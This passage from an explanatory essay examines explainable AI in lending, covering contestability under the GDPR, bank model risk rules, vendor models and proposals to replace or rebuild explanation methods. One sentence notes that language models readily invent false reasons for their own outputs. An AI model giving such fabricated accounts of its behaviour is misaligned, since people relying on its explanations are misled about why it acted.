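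The scores are meant as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. This caution is also justified because no method in the table can supply everything Article 86 requires. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure, such as whether a recruiter saw the ranking before or after reading the applications. Analysing the model alone cannot reveal this, so someone in the organisation has to record it.

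### Contesting a decision takes other evidence

The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the explanation is to help people exercise their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. The version the Court applied gives them the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that some scholars derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest. If they are right, even an accurate explanation fails at its main purpose when nobody can use it to challenge a mistake.

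*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the usual methods, such as counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, can reveal errors near a person's case but do not give sufficient grounds to overturn the decision. Suppose a counterfactual showed that the lender would have approved Ana if she had earned *less*. Something would clearly be wrong with the model, but the mistake might be approving the poorer applicant rather than refusing Ana.

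The paper proposes three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own ethical standards:

- **Predictive multiplicity:** different models predict about equally well but disagree about this person.
- **Incorrect feature values:** the model used wrong data, such as a late payment that belonged to someone else.
- **Neglected overruling evidence:** the model ignored a fact that should have changed the decision. Ana's stay in hospital when she missed her payment might qualify.

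A good explanation helps most with incorrect data, because it shows Ana which records to check. It can also show her that the lender recorded her history only as clean or not, which would prompt her to mention the hospital. But she cannot discover predictive multiplicity herself. The lender would have to train several models and tell her that they gave different results, which it has little reason to do voluntarily. A lender that took this evidence seriously would also need a rule for close cases, because with enough models of similar accuracy, it could often find one that favours the applicant.

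*Beyond Explanation* proposes giving applicants the right to query the model. Ana could change facts in her application, see whether the outcome changed and use the results in an appeal, without the lender disclosing the model's internals. This would be better than a letter, in which the lender chooses what to mention. But enough queries could still reveal those internals. If Ana's lender returned scores, eight queries would reveal the entire toy model. A large model would take far more, so a limit on queries could protect it while still letting Ana test the facts in her file. Many applicants would also need help interpreting the results.

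### Explanation or justification

Górski has a more basic objection to technical explanations. Researchers developed them to help engineers understand and improve models. In earlier studies, lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM did not know how to interpret it. Górski concludes that a lender that sends consumers such output creates a "regulatory fiction", in which it formally complies with the law but the consumer gains nothing.

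The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they justify it. Intuition or mood may influence a judge, but the parties to a case expect the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the outcome, not a report on the judge's state of mind. A judge who consults an expert cannot simply write that the expert has decided. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a credit score has a similar duty to give its own reasons.

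In such a letter, the lender might tell Ana that it considers late payments because borrowers with late payments have defaulted more often, that her file contains one, and that its lending policy therefore requires a refusal. This gives her more to dispute than a Shapley value of −20. She could argue that a single late payment is weak evidence of her ability to repay. The Consumer Credit Directive supports this argument because it requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about people's finances that is necessary and proportionate. Górski also cites GDPR guidelines under which companies should explain why they consider each category of data relevant.

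One objection is that a justification can be convincing without being the reason for the decision. If the model rejected Ana's application because of her postcode, the lender could still write a convincing letter about her late payment. Language models also readily generate false reasons, as they did when explaining why they had left Einstein off a list. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with expert-written rules to keep them accurate, but those rules would have to check each letter against what the decision model computed. The Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" would be pointless if lenders could choose any good reason afterwards.

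A reason for a rule may also fail to justify the decision in an individual case. Default statistics can justify counting late payments in general, but they cannot show that it was right to count the payment Ana missed while in hospital. Someone has to consider her circumstances to judge that, which uses up much of the time the lender saved by automating the decision. The directive's compromise is to provide human review for people who ask for it.

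A justification may also fail to give Ana the actionable knowledge that Górski wants her to have, since a lender may be able to fully defend a refusal even when the applicant has no recourse.

These problems are serious if a justification replaces a faithful explanation, but much less so if it builds on one. Górski reads the right to an explanation as covering both explanation and justification, with staff translating technical results into reasons a consumer can use. The technical explanation would show that payment history decided Ana's case, and the lender would then have to defend its use of payment history.

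### Explanations may discourage appeals

Most research on explanations measures their effect on people who use a model, and much less examines people who receive an unfavourable decision. One exception is a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, described in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that they had lost a court case decided with AI assistance. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

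| | No explanation | How the AI worked | How it reached its recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised people's confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22. Perceived fairness accounted for much of this increase in trust, and the most important part of perceived fairness was people's feeling that the court respected them. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal remained above the midpoint of the scale.

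The researchers see this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and legitimacy. But the reported averages don't show whether the people who gave up had hopeless cases, which would be good news, or justified appeals. Learning how an AI system works in general reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as learning how it reached the particular recommendation, although a general description gives people little basis for judging whether their own case was decided correctly. The participants only imagined losing, and someone who had lost a home or custody of a child might react differently.

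A better test would resemble tests of appropriate reliance. Researchers would show people correct and incorrect decisions and measure whether explanations made them more likely to contest the incorrect ones and less likely to contest the correct ones. By that standard, a letter that persuaded Ana to accept a refusal would succeed if the refusal was correct and fail if it was based on someone else's late payment, even if she found the letter equally respectful in both cases.

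## How organisations make their models comprehensible

To find out whether Ana was refused because of someone else's late payment, the lender's staff have to trace the payment to its source, identify the version of the model that scored her and know who can correct the mistake. No explanation algorithm can do this for them, so they depend on how the organisation divides the work and on what each person writes down for the others.

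Banks have detailed rules for this division. *Model risk management* is how a bank identifies, assesses and limits the harm that faulty or misused models could do to it. *Guideline E-23* from OSFI, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, defines five main roles. The owner coordinates the work, the developer builds the model, the reviewer checks it, the approver permits its use, and the user relies on its output. An owner may also be the developer or the user, but the review must be independent of development. The table applies these roles to Ana's lender and adds data staff and a complaint handler.

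| Step | Who | What this person has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Owner | Which decisions the score will influence, and who will need an explanation of them |
| Data records | Developer and data staff | Where each record came from, and whether a "clean" history means no late payment ever or none in three years |
| Model choice and documentation | Developer | Why the formula has a joint term for income and payment history, and what a simpler one would lose |
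| Validation | Reviewer | Whether the scores, and the reasons given to applicants, hold up under testing |
| Approval | Approver | The model's known weaknesses and how the lender will limit their effects |
| Daily use | Loan officer | What a score of 60 means, and which relevant facts it leaves out |
| Monitoring | Owner and reviewer | Which changes in the results would mean that the model no longer works |
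| Complaint | Complaint handler | Which data, model version and threshold led to this refusal |

### One credit model from purpose to complaint

The owner starts by writing down what the model is for. OSFI also expects the owner of a machine-learning model to consider at this stage how much explainability the use requires. The lender then gives the model a risk rating, based on factors such as the size of the loan portfolio, the model's complexity and its effect on customers. The rating determines how often reviewers examine the model and how senior the approver must be. A written purpose makes misuse easier to notice. If the marketing department wanted to use Ana's score to set credit card limits, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) would recommend considering further analysis first.

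OSFI expects data to have a documented origin and history, partly because this makes a model's outputs easier to explain. Suppose the lender matches payment records to applicants by name and date of birth, and Ana's file includes a late payment by another customer who shares both. A Shapley value of −20 for payment history would accurately describe what the model did with her file, but only the record of how the lender matched the data could show that the late payment wasn't hers.

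Developers should have to justify any complexity in the model they choose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a proposal that developers compare a complex model with simpler *challenger models* in various scenarios and show how much the added complexity improves performance.

The documentation covers the model's assumptions and limitations, and the experts whose judgment shaped it. An important limitation of the toy model is that it can't distinguish one missed payment from years of default. The developer may think this is too obvious to write down, but the loan officer needs to know it when Ana mentions her stay in hospital.

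The reviewer's job is to provide what the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The reviewer should test the explanations as well as the scores. For example, the reviewer could take 200 past refusals, change the fact that each letter gave as the reason, and count how many decisions change. If applicants were told that this fact was decisive but most of the refusals stand, the letters are misleading, even if the scores are accurate.

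An approver can accept a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them. The lender's committee might require an officer to review every refusal based on payment history alone. Officers then need training, and they would learn more from a page listing the facts that the score leaves out than from a validation report. They could then practise on old cases with known outcomes, since people may need such feedback before explanations help them.

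After the launch, the owner and reviewer watch for changes in performance, data and use. OSFI lists excessive overrides as one reason to retire a model. If officers overturn most refusals that depend on a single late payment, the lender probably needs a finer measure of payment history. Models that keep learning are harder to monitor because they have no obvious new version to review. In the letter published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI lets each institution define when such a model has materially changed.

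The guideline also requires an inventory that records each significant model's version, data sources, limitations, approved uses, reviewer and approver. The inventory doesn't cover individual decisions, so to answer Ana's complaint the lender also needs a log of her case, with the inputs at the time of the decision, the model version, the score, the threshold, any override and the explanation it sent. Institutions must keep retired models for a period as a benchmark or fallback, which would also allow staff to rerun her application on the model used to refuse it.

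With these records, the complaint handler can find the mismatched payment, rerun the application, see a score of 80 and get the refusal reversed. The handler also has to tell the owner and data staff, because the same matching rule may have affected other applicants who never complained.

### What practitioners report

A survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that many projects lack parts of this system. The 70.6% who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques, and 52.9% of all respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented. 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, the same share reported trouble explaining results to end users, and 38.2% reported trouble fitting explanations into their workflow.

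If the reviewer at Ana's lender can't check an explanation, nobody later in the process is likely to. Among respondents, 35.3% used quantitative measures and 11.8% had run user studies. Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, since a chart that describes the model poorly can still lead a developer to a bug, though it would be a weaker basis for a refusal letter.

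Only three of the 34 participants (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal. Even if the sample had been random, the true share who can't check quality could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%. It was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

Explanations often reach people who can't act on them. A developer can change the training data or parameters, while a doctor or loan officer may see that a rule is wrong but have no authority to retrain the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend specifying who may change what in response to an explanation. Ana's lender, for example, could give officers a form for reporting suspect rules and set a deadline for the owner to reply.

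### How banking rules imply explainability

In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents on model risk from five countries. Few mentioned explainability, but many of their provisions are hard to comply with unless models are explainable. Boards must understand models well enough to challenge them, developers must document a model's logic, and validators must judge whether its design makes sense. Under the US guidance then in force, business staff were expected to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs seemed wrong.

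These provisions are hard to apply to complex models. A validator can't conclusively attribute a deep network's output to particular combinations of inputs, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. The projected results of models that calculate a bank's capital must be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch supervisors have pointed out that an AI model's counterintuitive estimate can turn out to be better than the traditional one. A validator who rejected every surprising result would lose these better estimates, but one who accepted them all would let through mistakes like the pneumonia model's error about asthma.

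Risk ratings add to the difficulty because complexity and customer impact both raise a model's rating, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that the guidelines treat explainability as most important for the models that lack it.

### Accepting less explainability in return for safeguards

They propose letting banks and insurers use some complex models that fall short of the explainability standard. Such a model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, its shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and the institution would need safeguards. These include frequent tests of whether outputs are stable, closer human oversight and *circuit breakers*, which automatically stop a model in extreme situations. For high-impact uses, the institution would have to be ready to withdraw the model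 quickly.

When banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of loan or set a stricter *output floor*. With a floor of 80%, for example, a bank whose standard calculation gives €100 million would have to hold at least €80 million, even if its own model gives a lower figure.

An output floor limits the damage from a model's errors even if nobody understands the model. Most of the other safeguards also protect the bank better than they protect Ana. A stability test would pass a model that wrongly refused her every time, and a circuit breaker would not react to one bad refusal among thousands. Human oversight could help her, but in experiments people often fail to notice when a model is wrong. An exception is therefore easier to defend for capital calculations than for decisions about individuals.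 Even if a supervisor granted an exception, the lender would still have a legal duty to explain a refusal.

Insurance supervisors have set out a wider range of options. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper from their international association, under which supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where these affect consumers or solvency. Insurers could:

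- use only simple, explainable systems
- use complex systems only to challenge and refine traditional models
- deploy complex systems together with tools such as LIME or Shapley values, while recognising the tools' limits
- switch to a simpler model if the risk is high or the tools are inadequate
- make systems fail safely or pass unfamiliar cases to a person.

Using a complex system to refine a traditional one is attractive because the customer's price still comes from a readable formula. If a neural network showed that high mileage was riskier for new drivers than for experienced ones, actuaries could check the pattern and add a term for it. The insurer would gain some of the network's accuracy and could still explain how it actually calculated the price. This works less well for photos of car damage, where the patterns may not fit into a formula.

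The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a similar set of options in June 2026. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, treats explainability as a matter of degree. Limited explainability may be acceptable for some fraud detection, where complex models predict much better, but AI that lenders rely on heavily for credit decisions may need to be more explainable. Where a model is hard to explain, institutions should add controls such as narrower permitted uses, challenger models and more validation. If these controls can't reduce the risk to a level the institution accepts, the institution should consider a more explainable system, even if it performs worse.

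That last step limits the trade-off more clearly than the Financial Stability Institute's paper does, although the institution still decides how much risk it accepts. The consultation also suggests combining two or more explanation methods, although the methods could agree and still be wrong. The Board has since completed the practices, which are not binding, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported on the result in October.

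Supervisors also need a way to check what banks tell them. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a planned prototype that supervisors could use to examine banks' AI models for transparency, fairness and robustness. The partners are the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project would not set standards.

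The June 2026 consultation still described Noor's prototype as a future product, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. With independent tools, supervisors would not have to rely on a bank's own charts. But tools that query a model with artificial records can miss discrimination that a company has deliberately hidden, so supervisors would also need logs of real decisions.

### How the rules have changed since 2025

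Canada and the United States have replaced guidance that *Managing explanations* reviewed. The paper lists Canada's guideline as a draft, but Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) dates the final text to September 2025, the month the paper appeared. US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. The June 2026 consultation still cites the 2023 British principles and the 2021 Japanese ones.

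| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | April 2026 | 1 May 2027 |
| Institutions | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Excluded | Included |
| Explainability | Interpretability measures are one option for checking a model's design | Part of design, development, review and deployment |
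| If an institution doesn't follow it | No supervisory criticism for that alone | OSFI treats the guideline as its expectations |

The US agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, also withdraws a handbook for examiners and 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook had called for banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

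A language model that reads loan files would fall outside the US guidance, but the Federal Reserve still expects banks to apply suitable controls to such tools. Canada's OSFI told the industry that its principles are the same for every type of algorithm. The OCC said in April that the US agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

### Models bought from someone else

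Dividing the work is harder when the developer works for another company. Ana's lender may owe her an explanation of a score while the vendor holds the code, the training data and the test results. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.

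Supervisors disagree about what a bank should do when it lacks full information about a vendor's model. Japan's principles accept validation based on the best available information. The United Arab Emirates' standards treat a third-party model as unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it. When Canadian institutions asked OSFI what to do about vendors who refuse to share documentation, it replied that getting adequate documentation was up to each institution. OSFI also refused to give institutions a grace period to validate vendors' updates after they go live, although institutions can allow limited use of a model before validation is complete.

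A lender can write its needs into the contract or test the model from outside. These remedies provide different evidence.

| What the lender needs to know | Testing from outside | Contract with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Would a clean history have changed Ana's result? | Resubmit her application with that change | Permission to run such tests |
| Is the late payment hers? | Cannot show this | Access to the source record |
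| Has the model changed since her refusal? | Rerun a fixed set of test applications, which may miss some changes | Notice of updates, and a version number with every score |
| Does the score predict repayment among the lender's customers? | Compare scores with later repayments by approved borrowers | Results from the vendor's own tests |
| Does the training data resemble the lender's customers? | Can only hint at this | A description of the data |

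A small lender may have little power to negotiate these terms with a large vendor. Several lenders could ask for them together, or the law could require disclosure. In the EU, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models includes a standard documentation form. But disclosure may not be enough. The Financial Stability Board notes that even a model's developers may not understand how it turns inputs into outputs. If the vendor can't explain the model either, the lender can build its own simpler model and use the vendor's as a challenger. The lender loses some accuracy if the vendor's model is better, but it can answer Ana from its own records.

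The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their pupils' test results, and low scores could cost teachers their jobs. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not check the calculations. The district also told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

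In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The judge did not think SAS had to reveal its trade secrets, but reasoned that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm and still treat people fairly, the remedy is to stop using it. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could independently verify.

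## Arguments for rebuilding or replacing explainable AI

When a supervisor lets a bank use a hard-to-explain model in return for more testing, the testing partly replaces an explanation. Some researchers want to make this the general rule. Others want to keep explainable AI but rebuild it around clear definitions, causal models or a different kind of advice.

### Verification instead of explanation

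The most radical proposal comes from Afroogh and colleagues, a group of 49 researchers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation describes a black box through something simpler, such as a surrogate model or a set of importance scores.
2. If that description matched the black box completely, the black box would be interpretable and would need no separate explanation.
3. A post-hoc explanation of a real black box is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.
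4. Such explanations can mislead people, which is dangerous when the stakes are high.
5. Developers should therefore stop offering them to users, and qualified experts should verify and certify the model's performance instead.

They also present the second and third steps as a paradox. A complete explanation is superfluous, but an incomplete one has an unclear relation to the black box, so it needs a further model to explain that relation, and so on without end.

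The second step holds only for a description that people can understand. An exact copy of a neural network would match it completely but explain nothing. If someone found a complete description that people could follow, the field would have succeeded, which hardly seems contradictory. The group's definitions allow a model to be a black box "temporarily" and transparency to be "achieved".

The endless series of models is also avoidable, because a limited claim can be checked without another model. The lender can test "We would have approved Ana with a clean payment history" by resubmitting her application with that change. The claim is exactly true, although it leaves out nearly everything about the model, and it could be just as true of a black-box network with billions of parameters. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for such limited claims by requiring an explanation to be consistent with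 either the model or the specific behaviour it targets.

A true but partial explanation can still be useless. Afroogh and colleagues cite an example from Rudin in which a saliency method highlighted almost the same pixels to explain why an image of a dog might be a husky and why it might be a flute. They also describe a heat map that correctly marks a breast lesion but doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion and has to decide whether to take a biopsy. People tend to fill such gaps by assuming that the model used whatever they would have used. Ana's counterfactual is more useful because it tells her that nothing else in her file prevented approval. So the dilemma is a good reason not to present surrogates as the model's own reasons, but it doesn't rule out every post-hoc explanation.

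Afroogh and colleagues propose an alternative that resembles the approval of medicines. Doctors have safely prescribed paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understands its mechanism, because clinical trials showed that it works. Similarly, expert panels would test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify its performance under stated conditions and keep records of its accuracy. Other people would rely on the experts, as patients rely on doctors. Developers would keep attribution and similar tools for debugging, under the name "model-centered interpretability".

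One argument for rebuilding or replacing explainable AI draws on a study of 457 clinicians, in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not prevent this drop, but the figure doesn't show that they caused it, since the system's advice was biased. The study does support testing models for bias before doctors use them.

Testing can miss dangerous models too. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk predicted past deaths well, so it would have passed a test on hospital records. A trial in which the model decided who got intensive care might have revealed the problem, but only after patients had come to harm, whereas Caruana and colleagues found it by reading a graph. Certification therefore works best when someone also looks inside the model, which the proposal allows developers to do. Afroogh and colleagues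 acknowledge other risks, including delays, the biases of particular disciplines and a new divide between people with and without access to certified experts.

They also consider the objection that experts could verify the explanations, and reply that this would produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". But that reply assumes the explanations are false, which is what the experts would be checking. A reviewer could rerun the model to find out how many of the explanations in a sample of refusal letters were true.

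### Foundations before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues want to repair the field rather than replace it. They observe that organisations often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. They attribute this to researchers developing methods before agreeing what the methods were for or how to test them, so results don't accumulate and nobody can tell which method is better. They argue that more methods of the same kind would add to the confusion, and that researchers should give priority to definitions, required properties, evaluation and use in real workflows. They are not asking for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

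Their survey of 617 papers supports the claim about priorities, and their survey of practitioners suggests how those priorities affect practice. The 34 practitioners who responded named 40 different methods. Of them, 23.5% had not known which method to choose, and 26.5% had found it unclear how to set the method's parameters.

The proposal is most concrete about evaluation. Researchers would have to check automatic scores against people's performance on a particular task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommended, and make claims that an experiment could refute. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as a good example to follow, because "find the smallest change that reverses the decision" is a precise objective that others can test and criticise.

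They respond to the view that many current methods are too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers should drop them and explore new ones. They reply that foundations would consist of goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. They accept another view, that quick experiments help practitioners sooner, but think that well-developed principles could bring larger and more lasting gains.

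The strongest alternative view is that theory often comes after practice. Deep learning succeeded long before anyone could explain why it worked, and explainability might mature in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, errors on shared benchmarks, and that explainability has none. This reply is convincing, but it supports their call for evaluation more than their call for formal definitions, since deep learning succeeded with good tests and little theory. Their surveys also can't show that explanations go unused because definitions are missing. For example, an officer with no authority to change a decision won't act on even a well-defined explanation.

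### Explanation as causal knowledge

Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, agrees that the field lacks a shared standard but thinks that one exists. Karimi also signed the paper by Afroogh and colleagues, and led the work on causal recourse. The argument has four steps:

1. Explanations answer questions about data (what produced it?), models (how do they turn inputs into outputs?) or decisions (why this result, and what would have changed it?).
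2. An accurate and complete answer is one that agrees exactly with the true causal model of the system.
3. The true causal model determines every answer, and any other model gets at least one wrong.
4. A true causal model is therefore both sufficient and necessary for explanation.

A *structural causal model* combines equations like those used for causal recourse with a probability distribution for outside influences. Suppose a borrower's monthly savings equal income minus rent and other spending. If the rent had been £100 lower and nothing else had changed, the borrower would have saved £100 more. A purely statistical model could predict lower savings at the lower rent, because people with lower rents often earn less.

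The first of Karimi's two theorems, the sufficiency theorem, assumes full access to the true model, no causal loops, no unmeasured common causes and well-defined outside influences. Such a model can calculate what usually happens, what would happen after an intervention and what would have happened in a particular case. The result then follows almost immediately from the definition in the second step.

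The necessity theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of six questions, two each about data, models and decisions. Its conclusion, that a wrong model answers at least one of the six incorrectly, does little more than restate this assumption. It doesn't show that every explanation requires the true causal model. For example, the lender can find out whether a clean history would have changed Ana's result without knowing anything about what causes people to earn more or pay late.

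Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers rarely have but can try to approximate. Such an ideal can be useful, but this one measures only whether answers are correct, not whether anyone understands them. Anyone with a neural network's code and parameters already has the complete causal model of its computation. Karimi accepts that billions of components are too many for people to follow, and calls for *causal abstractions* that group them into a few meaningful variables. Finding those variables is most of the work explainability researchers already face.

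Causal models of the world outside the network are harder to obtain. Algorithms can look for them in data, but usually have to assume that there are no hidden common causes. Even unlimited data often fits several models equally well. For example, if income affects savings and savings affect repayment, the data can show the same pattern of correlations as it would if savings affected both income and repayment. Experiments could distinguish these models, but a lender can't assign incomes at random. The number of possible models also grows very fast with the number of variables, from 25 causal graphs without loops for three variables to more than four billion billion for ten.

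Karimi therefore recommends partial models that combine data with expert knowledge and feedback from users. These could still be an improvement, because a change in circumstances often affects only one causal mechanism. If rents rose, the equation for savings would still hold, but a correlation between rent and savings might not. Karimi also accepts that correlations may be enough to detect a bias or an anomaly. The amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs then depends on how someone wants to use it, which is a weaker claim than the theorems suggest.

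### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, starts from the person making the decision. He imagines two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Most decision software behaves like Bluster, who always announces the right answer and defends it. Prudence instead asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it.

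Miller gives two reasons why decision-support software should not normally recommend an option. Recommendations take control away from the people who are accountable for the decision. They also don't fit how experts decide, which is to pick out a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation encourages people to fixate on one option, and its explanation gives them only the case in its favour. Miller concludes that software should normally provide evidence for and against each option without recommending any, an approach he calls *evaluative AI*.

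In Miller's example, software narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion down to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support it, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. For Ana's application, the software would list her income and debt as reasons to approve and the blemish as a reason to refuse, and the officer could add her stay in hospital. He intends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers, which could include most consumer loans.

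One study he cites suggests that evidence against an option matters most. Trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence that it was wrong.

Miller himself raises the main objection, which is that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, especially since evidence takes more effort to use. He replies that people will engage more with a tool that leaves them in control and fits how they naturally think. The meta-analyses found little benefit from adding explanations to advice, which supports his complaint about current tools but can't show that his alternative works.

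### Tests of hypothesis-driven support

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison. Their software measured how strongly each fact *x* supports an option *h*:

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*) ]

If 30% of borrowers who default have an earlier late payment, compared with 10% of those who repay, a late payment triples the odds of default, raising an applicant's risk from 10% to 25%. The logarithm of this ratio is the late payment's weight. The software can add the weights of several facts if those facts are independent among borrowers who default and among those who repay. If late payments and overdrafts usually occur together, adding both weights would count the same financial trouble twice.

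The researchers asked 302 laypeople to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three price levels. The Brier score measures the error in people's stated probabilities, so a lower score is better.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence about all options |
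|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People made the best judgments when they saw evidence about all options, and they took no longer. But they still made mistakes when the evidence was misleading. For one expensive house, the evidence favored a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

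The model was also wrong about half of the houses, which favours any method that makes people less likely to follow it. If people reacted the same way to a better model, showing them evidence about all options would produce fewer correct answers than showing them a prediction once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This holds even if everyone who resisted a wrong prediction then chose the right price.

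*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The experiment used a model that was right in 15 of 20 cases.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
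| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the poor result for evidence on request may be due to chance. The results showed no sign of the improvement expected from Miller's argument. Only 63% of the people who could request evidence looked at both sides every time, and all the groups with evidence were slower than people without help. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence by default and used six facts about each house, while Kornowicz used 20 facts about each person. Kornowicz's model was also barely more accurate than people working alone, so it could not help them much.

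In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could use evidence alongside an AI system's verdict and explanation. They agreed with the system 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% of the time when they did not. But people chose when to use the evidence and may have done so when they already doubted the verdict, and agreeing less often is an improvement only if the verdict is wrong.

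Neither controlled experiment tested the approach with the experienced professionals Miller designed it for. Researchers have also extended it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using formal models of argument so that people can contest the evidence itself.

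### Where the proposals differ

The four proposals agree that a chart of input weights next to a recommendation is not enough. They disagree about whether people need explanations of a model whose performance experts have verified. Afroogh and colleagues think users generally don't. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an output may not need a faithful explanation, but think a developer looking for a fault does. Miller argues that a doctor using a well-tested model still has to make a decision, and can't tell from a certified accuracy of 90% whether this patient is one of the other 10%. Karimi is concerned with what people can do next, and a record of accurate predictions doesn't show which actions would change the outcome.

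They also seem to disagree about whether the correctness of an explanation depends on its user. Karimi says the true causal model determines which explanation is correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues call explainability "fundamentally human-centric", and in Miller's approach the relevant evidence depends on which option the person is considering. Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate choosing a question from answering it. The question of whether Ana would have been approved with a clean history has one correct answer, whoever asks, but whether that is the right thing to tell her depends on whether she wants to reapply, challenge the data or complain of discrimination. Karimi accepts that explanations must use concepts suited to their audience, and Moshkovitz and colleagues insist on testing whether an explanation is true of the model.

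The disagreement about verification matters most to someone contesting a decision. A certificate can't show whether the model was wrong about Ana. She needs to know which facts the lender used and which of them led to the refusal. Afroogh and colleagues would let experts challenge a model's outputs, so an expert could review her application from scratch. But if the late payment in her file belongs to someone else, the expert would be relying on the same false record the model used. Only Ana is likely to recognise the mistake, and she can do so only if somebody tells her that the payment counted against her.
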